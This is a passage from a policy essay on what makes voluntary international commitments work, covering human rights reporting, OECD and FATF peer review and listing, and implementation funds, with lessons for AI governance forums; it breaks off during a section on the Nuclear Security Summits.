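The 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. Audrey Azoulay, who then led the agency, said UNESCO would ask governments to "report regularly on their progress and practices", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. UNESCO also offers a readiness assessment, which examines how well prepared a country is to carry out the Recommendation.

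A report describes what a government has done since 2021, while an assessment identifies what it still lacks. In a 2025 submission to CSTD, UNESCO lists the assessment among its tools for implementing the Recommendation. For a country with few AI specialists, an assessment may be more useful than a blank reporting form because it gives officials a structured way to find the gaps.

A report or an assessment doesn't show that a government changed its policy. UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) came out four years after UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation, so any effect on laws or budgets would only now begin to appear. A researcher could look for such an effect by comparing the government's AI plans from before and after November 2025 and checking whether officials cited the assessment when they explained the changes.

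Selection will complicate this research because governments that ask for an assessment may already be planning an AI strategy. A strategy published a year later would therefore be weak evidence that the assessment had an effect. A narrower change would be stronger evidence. If an assessment found that no agency handled complaints about automated welfare decisions, and the government then created one and cited that finding as the reason, the assessment probably influenced the decision. Counting completed assessments would not identify such cases.

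### What repeated reporting did for torture

The best quantitative evidence that reporting can change behaviour comes from the UN Convention Against Torture, which requires governments to report within a year of joining and then at least every four years. Independent experts question each government's representatives in person and publish recommendations. Campaign groups can submit their own accounts, known as "shadow reports".

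*Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) studied 154 parties to the Convention against Torture between 1988 and 2014. It scored how well each country protected people from abuses such as torture, disappearances and political killings. A score of zero is the average across all countries and years, and one point is one standard deviation.

The effect of reporting is hard to measure mainly because reporting and a country's institutions affect each other. A review may lead a government to improve its institutions, and better institutions may then make the next report more likely. If an ordinary regression ignores institutions, its estimate of the effect includes improvements that had other causes, but holding institutions constant removes part of the effect.

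To deal with this, Creamer and Simmons first estimated each country's chance of going through a review in each year, using factors including its income, population, political system, past reviews and earlier human rights scores. They then gave more weight to countries whose actual review history was unlikely given those estimates. In simplified form, a reviewed country with a 20% chance of review gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, while one with an 80% chance gets 1/0.8 = 1.25. The weighting makes reviewed and unreviewed countries more alike on the measured characteristics.

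A single review raised a country's score by an estimated 0.15 points two years later, which was barely distinguishable from zero. A country's history of reviews mattered more, with one additional cycle raising the score by about 0.235 points. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 points between 2004 and 2005, when a new president was removing authoritarian officers from the army and police.

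The weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences. Creamer and Simmons calculated that the result would lose significance at the 5% level if reviewed countries had an unmeasured advantage of about 0.1 points, or roughly two-fifths of the estimated effect. An advantage of that size is possible, because governments that keep returning to the committee may care more about preventing torture. However, countries that never reported started with better average scores than those that did, and the reporting countries later overtook them.

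Reporting may work mainly through domestic politics. Each review gives campaigners, journalists and legislators new information and a date on which to use it. In the 49 reviews between 2007 and 2014 that Creamer and Simmons examined, the committee typically received more than five shadow reports for every government report, and local groups usually wrote more of them than international groups did. Newspaper coverage in fifteen Latin American countries rose sharply in the year of a review.

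Chile shows how slowly this can work. In 2009 the committee told it to bring its legal definition of torture into line with the convention. President Michelle Bachelet proposed a bill that September and cited the recommendation, but it never left the lower house. Ten deputies introduced another bill in 2014, again to comply with the committee. That bill became law in 2016, after senators had removed an article that would have ruled out amnesties and time limits for torture.

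Chile's lawmakers recorded their reasons, which is much stronger evidence than a rise in a score alone. But Latin America is a favourable region for this mechanism because it has fairly free newspapers and active campaign groups. Creamer and Simmons chose it for that reason and expect a much weaker effect in stable autocracies, where people risk punishment for speaking out.

The same researchers reached a similar conclusion about women's rights. *Assessing International Progress on Women’s Rights*, a summary from the University of Pennsylvania, reports that self-reporting under human rights treaties led to positive changes in domestic policy.

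The review of treaties by Poirier, Hoffman and colleagues found no benefit from transparency provisions, but it counted the provisions whether or not governments followed them. Creamer and Simmons instead counted completed reviews.

The bigger problem for technology forums is that the reporting duties in these studies are legally binding and come with expert questioning, so the studies don't show what a voluntary report would achieve if a secretariat merely filed it. Even with a binding duty, many governments didn't report on time. At the end of 2017, 62 of the 162 parties to the torture convention (38%) had a report overdue. Of these, 25 had never submitted their first report and 37 were late with a later one, although some had official extensions.

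### Ritual and burden

Many specialists think human rights reporting has become a ritual. Emilie Hafner-Burton, an American political scientist quoted by Creamer and Simmons, wrote that the reports "often don't seem to lead to results that matter". Other critics point out that rich democracies ignore the experts' advice, and that the growing number of treaties is overloading the system.

Creamer and Simmons found that a country's type of government predicts how honest its reports are. Autocracies often file reports that hide abuses, while established democracies tend to admit shortcomings. New democracies report less often, but their reports are exceptionally good. A forum that praised governments for filing on time would therefore reward some of the least honest reporters.

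Small administrations have a different complaint. At the July 2026 session on cyber security, Vanuatu listed four kinds of contact network it has to run at once, "often through the same handful of officials". It wanted governments to exchange national information routinely and not "as a reporting burden".

The same reports take up a much larger share of staff time in a small ministry than in a large one. If a government files six international digital reports a year and each takes 15 working days, the total is 90 days, or about 40% of one official's year. That is less than 1% of staff time in a ministry with 60 digital policy officials, but 14% in a ministry with three. Those three might otherwise spend that time carrying out the commitments.

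Defenders of reporting reply that preparing the reports builds capacity. To answer the cyber survey, a government has to find out which office handles each norm, and it may discover that no office handles some of them. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN, 2025) published a checklist for the same norms, which suggests responsible agencies and a process for bringing them together. *The Proof Is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) includes learning and capacity building among four ways in which reporting might improve human rights.

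This reply is plausible, but the direction of causation is uncertain. In the torture study, countries with a national human rights institution were considerably more likely to report. Reporting may help create these institutions, but countries that already have them also find it easier to report. South Korea's and Ghana's praise for the cyber survey is more direct evidence, though both governments chose to use the survey.

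The other defence of requiring reports is that even a dishonest one gives critics a chance to challenge the government. Creamer and Simmons found practically no relationship between the quality of a government's report and the number of shadow reports campaigners submitted. Campaigners responded to the government's record, and the review gave them an occasion to present it. This defence depends on someone reading the critics' reports and questioning the government about them. WSIS invites campaigners to send their own reports, but ITU's request doesn't include a hearing where a minister must respond to them.

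A secretariat could reduce the burden of reporting by filling in each government's form from public sources and asking the government only to correct and complete it. A secretariat that keeps national profiles, as UNIDIR does, already has much of the material. Small countries would save time, and governments that didn't respond would still have an entry. Some governments might object to a draft that makes them look bad, but their objections would be useful if they included corrections.

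### Signs that a reporting system is failing

Falling response rates are the easiest sign to spot if the secretariat publishes how many reports were due and how many arrived. They can also make the results look better. Suppose 80 countries report on school internet access. Half have connected 90% of their schools and half have connected 50%, so the average is 70%. If 20 of the weaker countries stop reporting, the average rises to about 77%, even though no country has connected another school. A secretariat should therefore compare results only for the countries that reported both times.

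Reports that contain only success stories are another bad sign. If 50 governments report on a difficult commitment and none admits to missing a deadline or cancelling a programme, the form probably encourages publicity. It would help to ask each government which commitment it made least progress on, because every government has one.

Unanswered questions matter most when the same government leaves them blank repeatedly. One blank may mean that a ministry lacks data, and a question that many countries leave blank may be badly drafted. But if a government leaves the same question blank for three rounds and nobody asks why, either nobody is reading the reports or nobody is willing to press the government. The secretariat can track this by publishing a list of unanswered questions, with the date it first asked each one and the date of any reply.

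A forum should also check whether anyone uses its reports. Creamer and Simmons searched newspapers and parliamentary debates for references to the torture committee, and a forum could do the same for its reports at little cost. If journalists, legislators and campaigners never mention the reports, governments have little reason to write them carefully.

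## Peer review and outside consequences

Peer review makes it harder for a government to leave an awkward question unanswered, because officials from other governments follow up under a procedure that the reviewed government accepted in advance. In some fields, prosecutors, banks or customers also act on a bad result.

### One review cycle, step by step

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs one of the more demanding reviews. It examines how governments carry out the Anti-Bribery Convention, a 1997 treaty that requires them to make it a crime for their own companies and citizens to bribe foreign officials. A review in Phase 3, the version that began in 2010, went roughly as follows.

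1. The government assesses itself by answering a questionnaire about its laws, investigations and prosecutions.
2. Examiners from other member countries visit with OECD staff and question officials, prosecutors and companies, including about particular cases.
3. The examiners draft findings and recommendations, and the government can point out mistakes.
4. All the members discuss the draft. They decide by "consensus minus one", so the reviewed government can't block the report on its own.
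5. The OECD publishes the report.
6. The government later reports on what it has done about the recommendations, and examiners return in the next round to check what is still missing.

Peer review reports can be blunt. *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2017) quotes one on Australia, where police had received 28 referrals about foreign bribery but only one case had led to prosecutions. If Australia had written the report itself, it could have presented the 28 referrals as evidence of activity.

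Other reviews leave out some of these steps or add others. The table compares the OECD's reviews with the UN's Universal Periodic Review of human rights and the evaluations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing.

| | Universal Periodic Review | OECD anti-bribery review | FATF evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | A few hours of questions in Geneva | Questionnaire and visit | Study of the country's laws, then a visit |
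| Findings | Separate recommendations from any government that wants to make one | One report, which the members discuss | One report, with a rating for each standard |
| The reviewed government's power | Can decline any recommendation | Can't block the report alone | Can dispute the draft before members adopt it |
| After a bad result | Another review about five years later | Public criticism and follow-up | Closer monitoring and possibly a place on a public list |

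### The Universal Periodic Review and easy recommendations

The UN Human Rights Council has reviewed every UN member in turn since 2008. The reviewed government says which recommendations it accepts and merely "notes" the rest. Governments accept roughly three-quarters of all recommendations. UPR Info, a Geneva organisation that promotes the process, estimated in *Beyond Promises* (2014) that, about halfway to their next review, governments had at least partly carried out 48% of the recommendations.

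Both rates depend heavily on what the recommendations ask for. Edward McMahon, an American political scientist, sorted recommendations by how much action they required and found that governments accepted requests to continue existing policies much more readily than requests for a specific change. A request to continue an existing policy has no depth, because the government can satisfy it without changing anything.

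Friendly governments can raise a country's acceptance rate by making easy recommendations. Suppose a country accepts 95% of 120 easy recommendations and 45% of 80 specific ones, for a total of 150 out of 200, or 75%. If its allies add another 100 easy ones and it accepts 95 of them, its rate rises to about 82%, even though it has accepted nothing more that is difficult. A forum that copies this model should publish separate rates for easy and specific recommendations.

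### When officials feel pressure

Without outside consequences, peer reviews work only if officials care what their colleagues in other governments think or what the public at home will read. In *Fears of the Peers?*, Carraro, Conzelmann and colleagues studied this by surveying and interviewing participants in five different peer reviews.

The amount of pressure varied between the reviews. How a review was set up and whether participants accepted pressure as a proper part of it mattered more than the policy area, the organisation running the review or the participants' expertise, none of which explained the difference. This suggests that AI forums could hold demanding reviews even on a technical subject or in a UN setting. However, it is much easier for a chair to rewrite a procedure than to persuade 193 governments that embarrassing each other is acceptable.

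Carraro and colleagues measured pressure as participants described it, but an official embarrassed in Geneva may have no influence over the budget at home. Drago Kos, who chaired the OECD's anti-bribery group, admitted that "we cannot literally force them to do anything" and that a country with little interest in its image might not do much.

### What the OECD reviews did to bribery in Vietnam

The best evidence that a peer review can change behaviour in practice comes from foreign companies in Vietnam. Jensen and Malesky studied whether companies from countries in the Anti-Bribery Convention paid fewer bribes once Phase 3 of the convention's peer reviews began. Earlier phases had checked the wording of national laws and whether governments applied them properly. Phase 3 examined whether governments actually punished companies.

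Companies that face prosecution at home have good reason to lie about bribery, so the researchers used a list experiment. Half the companies received a list of three harmless ways to speed up business registration, such as following the instructions on a website. The other half received the same list plus a fourth item, paying an informal charge. Each company reported only how many items applied to it, so nobody could tell which ones it meant. The averages were 1.63 for the short list and 1.88 for the long one, which implies that about 25% of the companies had paid a bribe.

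Among companies from convention countries, the share was 30% for those that registered before 2010 and 22% for those that registered later. Among companies from other countries, the share was 21% for the earlier group and almost 27% for the later one. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore (22 − 30) − (27 − 21) = −14 percentage points. The researchers' regressions give estimated reductions of 12 to 28 points, but the estimate isn't statistically significant when they control for the home country's income, population and democracy.

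The 14-point estimate is accurate only if bribery among companies from convention countries would also have risen by six points without the reviews. But in a later summary, Jensen and Malesky suggest that Vietnamese officials might have demanded more in bribes from other companies to make up for lost income. In that case, the reviews caused part of the increase in the comparison group, and the estimate overstates how much companies from convention countries improved.

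Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) call this problem "regulatory leakage". The Duke Center for International Development's *Did OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery* reports that bribery by companies from countries outside the convention rose enough to offset the reduction among companies from member countries. For instance, if half of all new companies had come from member countries, the overall share paying bribes would have fallen from 25.5% to 24.5%. An AI agreement that covers only some developers could have the same weakness if customers who want fewer safeguards move to developers outside it.

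Jensen and Malesky also tried to separate the effect of a bad reputation from the effect of prosecution. The decline came from a small group of companies from countries that actively prosecuted bribery, whereas companies from all the convention countries should have cut back if reputation alone had been enough. British companies are the clearest case, with a fall from 45% to 24% around the time of the UK's Bribery Act of 2010. Companies from countries with weak enforcement stayed at about their earlier level, and Jensen and Malesky guess that fear for their reputation stopped them from getting worse.

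The reviews probably contributed to the prosecutions. Convention countries opened 150 new investigations in the four years after Phase 3 began, up from 80 in the four years before. But the OECD's Secretary-General found "little or no enforcement" in more than half of the countries. The convention is also a binding treaty that gives prosecutors laws they can use against companies abroad. A review of voluntary AI pledges would not be backed by prosecutors, so the Vietnam results probably overstate what it could achieve.

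### How the Financial Action Task Force makes recommendations costly

FATF is more like a technology forum, because its recommendations are not legally binding. The G7 set it up in 1989, and in 1990 it published 40 recommendations for fighting money laundering. It has 39 members and a staff of about 65, but more than 200 economies have promised to follow its standards through nine regional bodies, according to *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022).

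FATF began with peer review and later added consequences. Evaluators rate each country on every recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant, and separately assess whether its system works in practice. A country with too many failing ratings becomes eligible for listing. FATF gives it time to improve and names it publicly if it makes too little progress. Most listed countries go on the "grey list", which FATF updates three times a year. Formally, being on this list means only that a country is under closer monitoring. FATF has called for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

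In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse explained how the grey list puts pressure on governments. International banks have to check risky customers more carefully but often struggle to tell which ones are risky, so they add the list to their risk models. Customers in listed countries then face delays and higher costs, and some lose access to foreign banks altogether. Local banks lose business and, unusually for banks, lobby for stricter regulation of themselves by pressing their own government to pass the laws FATF wants.

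The banks act because their regulators fine them if they fail to screen customers. Morse put the fines for such failures at close to $2 billion in 2021. The standards are soft law for governments, but banks apply them under binding national laws. This arrangement also protects FATF from lobbying. As Zerden notes, a listed government can't ask FATF to tell banks to lift their restrictions, because FATF never told them to restrict business with most of the listed countries.

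### Listing and new laws

According to figures from Morse's talk, fewer than 10 countries had strong laws against financing terrorism in 2001, about 20 had them in 2009, and more than 100 had them in 2015. This means one or two countries a year adopted such laws before 2010, and about 13 a year did afterwards.

The UN Security Council ordered every government to make terrorist financing a crime soon after the attacks of September 2001, and many quickly passed laws with large gaps. The rapid improvement came only after FATF published the first of its current lists in February 2010. This timing suggests that, in this case, a non-binding standard with consequences achieved more than a binding order without them.

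Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, tested the link statistically and concluded that listing significantly increased the number of countries with such laws. The automatic threshold for eligibility makes this conclusion more credible, because it leaves members less room to list only the governments they expect to give in. Comparing listed with unlisted countries could still understate the effect, because some governments may pass laws to avoid being listed.

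Fear of the banks may explain only part of the improvement. Many countries go on the grey list after promising FATF to carry out a reform plan, so some of them may already be willing to change. Evaluators also tell a government exactly which law it lacks, so part of the improvement could come from clear advice, as supporters of the managerial view would expect.

### Whether money actually leaves

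If the list works through banks, less money should reach listed countries, but the evidence is mixed. Morse found a large fall in international bank lending to listed countries between 2010 and 2015. *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*, a summary of the research by the law firm White & Case, puts the fall at about 16%. Using data from the SWIFT payment network, Collin, Cook and Soramäki found in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments, but they found only limited evidence of an effect on trade.

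The result for bank lending is fragile. Morse's main model used only 656 quarterly observations, because many countries had no data for some of the control variables. Dropping those variables raises the number of observations to 2,680, but the estimated fall in lending shrinks to less than 3% and is no longer statistically significant. Banks also have other sources of information, including companies that sell risk profiles of individual customers, so they may not need a list of countries.

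The newest study does find an effect. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, looks for sudden changes in money flows when FATF published its decisions. It estimates that listing cuts inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of a country's quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, that is about $325 million to $650 million per quarter. The loss falls mainly on emerging and developing economies.

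*Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a study from La Trobe University, may explain part of the disagreement. It found signs of economic harm mostly between 2008 and 2015, and some positive signs later. From 2016, FATF greylisted only countries that had agreed to a reform plan, so investors may have started to see greylisting as a sign that things would improve.

Governments can respond to the threat of listing even if the real damage is small. Suppose a finance minister thinks there is a 50% chance that listing will cost the country $400 million. The minister should then accept any reform that costs less than $200 million and removes the risk, even if the true loss would be only $50 million. Officials who already want reform can also use the threat to win arguments at home. If the fear is exaggerated, the effect could fade once enough countries have been listed and come out unharmed.

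### Market pressure and the Basel Accord

The 1988 Basel Accord on bank capital was also soft law, and it spread well beyond the countries that negotiated it. Under the accord, a bank needed capital of at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, or $8 million for an ordinary company loan of $100 million.

In 2002 Daniel Ho, an American legal scholar, asked why countries had implemented the accord. D'Rosario and Zeleznikow (2018), in *Compliance with International Soft Law*, report that Ho attributed implementation mainly to democracy. Their own model of 70 countries supports this and finds that national savings rates and government effectiveness are also predictors. The model is a neural network, which can fit 70 cases closely without showing why any of those countries acted. Still, the result for government effectiveness suggests that the ability to carry out a rule matters as well as pressure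 to adopt it.

Beth Simmons compared rules on bank capital with rules against money laundering in *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001). A bank with plenty of capital looks safer to lenders and customers, so other countries' regulators had their own reasons to copy the Basel rules. Countries had less reason to copy rules against money laundering, because a bank that asks no questions about its customers' money may attract more business, so powerful governments had to apply pressure.

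The Basel negotiations also involved pressure. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a capital standard. Banks from other countries, particularly Japan, needed access to New York and London, so their governments had a strong reason to join a common standard before the United States and Britain imposed theirs.

Most technology pledges probably resemble the rules on money laundering more than those on bank capital. Customers may prefer an AI model that leaks less of their data, and a company can profit from offering one. But they gain little from expensive tests for risks that mostly threaten other people, so a company that skips those tests can sell a cheaper product.

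### Laws on paper

FATF has been much better at getting laws passed than at getting them enforced. *Estimating Money Launderings Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96% of countries comply or largely comply with the recommendation to make money laundering a crime. Yet field experiments show that banks often fail to screen customers properly, and a leak from HSBC's Swiss branch revealed that bankers had helped clients hide about €180 billion from tax authorities.

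Most governments have similarly followed FATF's recommendation to outlaw terrorist financing without enforcing the law effectively. Almost every country now has such a law, but nearly 70% of those FATF has assessed have major or structural weaknesses in prosecuting the crime, according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*, which summarises FATF's 2025 report.

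Nobody has shown that listing reduces crime. Zerden notes that Morse did not test this and called it a crucial question for further research. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* reports a preliminary finding that terrorism was still increasing in listed countries three years after listing. Countries with serious conflicts are more likely to be listed, so this doesn't mean that listing causes terrorism. Still, the finding means that a new law isn't enough evidence that the world has become safer.

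FATF has responded by giving more weight to how well systems work in practice, particularly in the round of evaluations that began in late 2025. This is the right change, but effectiveness is harder to judge than the wording of a law. Evaluators will have to use more discretion, and governments will find it easier to accuse them of bias.

### Harm and unequal treatment

Listing a country hurts people who had no part in its failure. In the Philippines, sending remittances became more expensive while the country was on the list, according to Morse's talk. Some banks stop serving whole countries because checking individual customers costs more than the business is worth.

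Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that only 40% to 70% of lost inflows return after a country is delisted, probably because banks take longer to rebuild relationships than to end them. A country that lost $500 million a quarter while listed would still lose $150 million to $300 million a quarter after making the reforms. A forum that wants consequences to encourage reform should make them easy to reverse, or governments will gain less from reforming.

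The June 2025 lists included 12 African countries, more than from any other region, and only three places from the Global North, according to Insight Threat Intelligence. Morse called the system "very unequal" because a small group makes rules for everyone else. *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, an analysis from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that member governments are politicising the lists.

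Morse counted at least 18 official US allies on the list, and it has included Turkey, a member of both NATO and FATF. The list therefore isn't simply a tool of American policy. A more serious complaint is that wealthy countries rarely appear on it, even though they were among the worst performers in the screening experiments Nershi describes. A simple check for the right laws fails a poor country that lacks them but can miss careless banks in a rich country that has them.

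Stricter standards don't harm every part of an economy. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) studied the effects of evaluations, whether or not a listing followed, and found that trade between countries fell by 4% on average, but foreign direct investment rose by 8%.

### When outside pressure works

These cases suggest three conditions for outside pressure: somebody with money or market access has to use the result of the review, the result has to be simple, and the user has to have a reason to check it. Banks use FATF's list because it is simple and their regulators may fine them if they ignore risky customers. If investors or customers gain nothing from checking a review, a bad result will do little harm to the reviewed party.

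Governments and companies are also more likely to comply when a small group controls something that outsiders need. FATF's members include nearly all the important financial centres, so a bank that loses access to them has few alternatives. New York and London played the same role for the Basel Accord. Outsiders who can easily go elsewhere will do so, as when businesses avoid strict countries by registering in lax ones.

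The standard has to be checkable, so that different reviewers would reach much the same verdict. Reviewers can easily check whether a country has a law against terrorist financing, but not whether its banks are vigilant, and the results on vigilance are much worse. Reviewers also need credibility. In 2019 the European Commission tried to publish its own list of risky countries, but EU governments rejected it after objections from countries including the United States and Saudi Arabia.

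Governments seldom agree to reviews that meet all these conditions. Guzman observes that monitoring is often weak or missing even in treaties. FATF started with a small group of like-minded rich countries and did not begin listing other countries until 2000, eleven years after its creation. A UN forum that includes every country from the start would have to persuade the likely targets to vote for the list.

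### Whether AI has an equivalent

FATF lists countries because a country's regulator is responsible for all its banks. AI customers choose a company's model, so a list of companies or models would be more useful to them than a list of countries. The table applies the three conditions to four possible sources of pressure on AI developers.

| Source of pressure | Would anyone use the result? | Does a small group control access? | Is the standard checkable? |
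|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Yes, where a regulator can fine or exclude a company | Yes, for large markets such as the EU | Partly, since regulators can check documents and tests more easily than safety |
| Public procurement | Yes, if contracts require it | Only if several large governments act together | Yes, for a narrow requirement such as a completed outside test |
| Insurance | Possibly, if insurers can link the result to claims | No, because large companies can cover their own losses | Not well, because insurers have few past losses to learn from |
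| Chip supply | Only if governments order it | Yes, to an unusual degree | Yes for the number of chips, but not for how safely a company uses them |

Market access is the closest equivalent to FATF's arrangement. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers general-purpose models in the EU, wherever it is based. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet the Act's requirements, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. As with FATF, a separate binding law gives the voluntary text its force. However, this pressure falls on companies and doesn't make governments keep their own promises.

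Public procurement would be easier to start, because a government can change its own contracts without waiting for a treaty. Whether it would be enough depends on whether a developer would lose more money by refusing an outside test than by taking it. A hypothetical developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue, 5% of it from governments that buy only models that have completed the test, would lose $2 billion by refusing. If the test would delay a new model by two months and cost $3 billion in lost sales, the developer would give up the contracts. If banks and hospitals adopted the same rule and raised the share to 20%, refusing would cost $8 billion, and the developer would take the test.

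Insurers could do something similar by charging less to companies that pass a review. But they set prices from past claims, and there are none for a new kind of AI accident. They also cap payouts, so a premium can't reflect the full damage from a disaster that would exceed the cap many times over.

Chips best meet the condition of control. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. But these companies have no reason of their own to refuse a customer that has broken a safety pledge. Governments would have to order them to, as the United States already does when it restricts chip exports for security reasons. Such orders are closer to sanctions than to market pressure, and a government that expected to lose its chip supply for breaking a pledge would probably not make the pledge.

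All four sources of pressure depend on a standard that a buyer or regulator can check. They can easily check whether a company has published a safety policy, but companies could produce the document and change little else, as many governments did for FATF. A requirement to let outside testers examine the version that customers will use, and to publish the findings, would be harder to meet with paperwork alone.

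## Paying for implementation

Outside pressure, such as criticism from other governments, can make a government want to keep a promise, but it doesn't provide the money to do so. A small country that pledges to test the AI systems in its hospitals, for example, has to pay for specialists and computers.

### Two separate budgets

Running a forum usually costs far less than carrying out what governments agree there. The forum's secretariat pays for staff, interpreters and delegates' travel. One or two donors can cover much of this, and they see a result within months. Implementation costs fall on many ministries for years, and often no office is responsible for raising the money. A forum can therefore keep meeting even if no one can afford to act on what it discusses. The Internet Governance Forum, for example, has been meeting on voluntary donations since 2006.

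The UN AI Dialogue could end up in this position. Resolution 79/325 encourages donors to support the Dialogue and to pay for people from developing countries to attend. The UN's Digital Cooperation Fund is raising money for this travel, according to its *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). With that help, an official could attend the Dialogue in New York in May 2027 and agree that every country should be able to test AI systems, even if the official's own ministry has no budget for testing.

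### The Digital Solidarity Fund

Abdoulaye Wade, then president of Senegal, wanted WSIS to raise money for implementation directly. In March 2003 he proposed a worldwide tax on computers, network equipment and electronic communications, under UN supervision, according to tekool's (2003) summary of his newspaper article, *« Fossé numérique et solidarité numérique » par A. Wade*. According to APC, an international network of campaign groups, developing countries took up the idea of a "digital solidarity fund", but developed countries replied that existing funding was largely adequate if developing countries used it better.

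Japan and the European Union resisted every reference to the Digital Solidarity Fund. On 9 December 2003, the day before the summit opened, the EU agreed to mention it with the word "voluntary" attached, according to Isis International's *Digital Solidarity Fund on hold till 2005*. The summit then passed the question to a task force.

On the last day of the summit, Wade, the mayors of Geneva and Lyon, and the president of the province of Turin created the fund themselves rather than wait. Geneva, Lyon and Senegal contributed about €1 million, according to ITU's *The Global Digital Solidarity Fund*. The fund officially launched in Geneva on 14 March 2005.

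The fund's founders expected regular income from what they called the Geneva Principle. A public authority would add a clause to its calls for bids on computer equipment and services, requiring the winning bidder to pay 1% of the contract's value to the fund out of its profit. Each authority could choose whether to include the clause, but suppliers were bound by it once it was included. The city of Geneva adopted it in January 2005, and the Swiss town of Delémont promised to do the same.

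In November 2005, the Tunis session of WSIS "welcomed" the fund, which left governments free not to contribute. Ghana and the EU had worked out this compromise wording months earlier, according to ALAI's *Report from Geneva WSIS 2 Prepcom* (2005).

The Global Digital Solidarity Fund planned to spend 60% of its money in the least developed countries and prioritized health and education. Its projects included telemedicine in Africa and second-hand computers for schools. It raised only about $6.4 million in nearly four years, and its secretariat closed on 26 January 2009, according to the South Centre's *The Status of the Global Digital Solidarity Fund (DSF)*.

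### Why the fund collapsed

The 1% clause seems to have raised very little. The donations and pledges that ITU listed around the launch add up to roughly $7 million at the exchange rates of the time, more than the $6.4 million the fund raised in its whole life. Either many of those donors didn't pay, or almost all the fund's income came from them. Even if the clause had raised the full $6.4 million, it would have covered only $640 million of contracts, a tiny part of what the world's public authorities spent on technology in those years.

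Opposition from rich countries is the most obvious explanation. Wade told the French newspaper *Libération* that France was the only EU member to have contributed. These countries accepted some spending on digital development but apparently objected to a new institution they had not designed. GISWatch's *Innovative financing mechanisms to bridge the digital divide* explains that they preferred to keep to the Monterrey Consensus, a 2002 UN agreement on development finance. A later World Bank programme, the Digital Development Partnership, has raised $50 million since 2017, mainly from the aid budgets of rich governments.

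The South Centre also blames the fund's unsystematic, non-binding way of raising money. Voluntary funding can work, however, when large donors support it. The Global Fund, which pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, relies on pledges that are often non-binding, but only about 8.5% of them have gone unpaid, according to Donor Tracker's *Multilateral Funding Tracker*. The Digital Solidarity Fund had no such donors. Suppliers could also add the clause's 1% to their bids, so a city that adopted the clause risked paying more for its computers while other countries benefited.

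The third explanation is mismanagement. The journalist Cyrus Farivar later described the fund as "woefully wasteful, or at least grossly mismanaged". According to a news report shortly before the fund closed, it had spent about €900,000 on some 20 projects, roughly a fifth of what it had raised. If that figure is right, the criticism is fair, although the fund may have had other projects under way.

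The refusal of Japan and the EU to support the fund best explains why it stayed small. They opposed it before it had spent anything, and a voluntary clause could not make up for their refusal. Poor management may have discouraged donors from giving again, but it better explains why the fund achieved so little with the money it had.

### The Multilateral Fund for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund had the support that the Digital Solidarity Fund lacked. In the late 1980s, China and India expected to make millions of refrigerators using CFCs, the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They refused to join the Protocol unless richer countries helped pay for alternatives. The parties agreed in 1990 to create the fund, and China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. This is good evidence that the money affected who took part.

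The parties refill the fund every three years. A panel of experts first estimates what developing countries will need to meet their next deadlines. Governments then negotiate a total and divide it among the richer parties using the scale for UN membership dues, which depends mainly on national income. If they agreed on $600 million, a country with a 5% share would owe $30 million, or $10 million a year. Every finance ministry therefore knows in advance what it owes. The budget grew from $240 million for 1991–1993 to $965 million for 2024–2026. The rule doesn't guarantee full payment, and Russia and some other former Soviet states fell far behind.

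The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", which are the extra costs of complying with the Protocol. Suppose a refrigerator factory has to spend $1 million on equipment that works without CFCs. It would have spent $300,000 on replacing old machines anyway, and the new process saves $100,000 in running costs. The incremental cost is therefore $600,000. Judging follow-through requires the same comparison with what would have happened otherwise, but here negotiators make it in advance and in dollars.

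A committee with seven members from developing countries and seven from richer ones approves the grants. It pays for large national plans in instalments, and it can withhold or reduce an instalment if a country uses more of the chemicals than it agreed to.

Developing countries had ended almost all production and use of CFCs by 2010. Worldwide, governments have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the Protocol controls, and the ozone layer is recovering.

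However, the Multilateral Fund belongs to a binding treaty. Developing countries that received grants had legal deadlines to meet, and the Protocol restricts trade in the chemicals with countries outside it. Substitutes also became cheaper. The results therefore can't show what the grants would have achieved alone, and a voluntary forum that copied the fund without the deadlines and trade rules should expect weaker results.

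Even with legal duties and generous funding, the parties needed outside checks. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China, even though the fund had already paid China to close its CFC production. They detected the increase by measuring the air, and factory owners could not falsify those measurements.

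### Paid pledges at the Nuclear Security Summits

The Nuclear Security Summits are a closer model for a technology forum because their commitments were not binding. Leaders of about 50 countries met in 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016 to discuss how to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. They issued joint statements, and many governments also brought specific national pledges, which diplomats called "house gifts". From 2012, groups of governments offered joint pledges, known as "gift baskets". In one 2014 gift basket, 35 countries promised to meet the aims of international guidelines on nuclear security.

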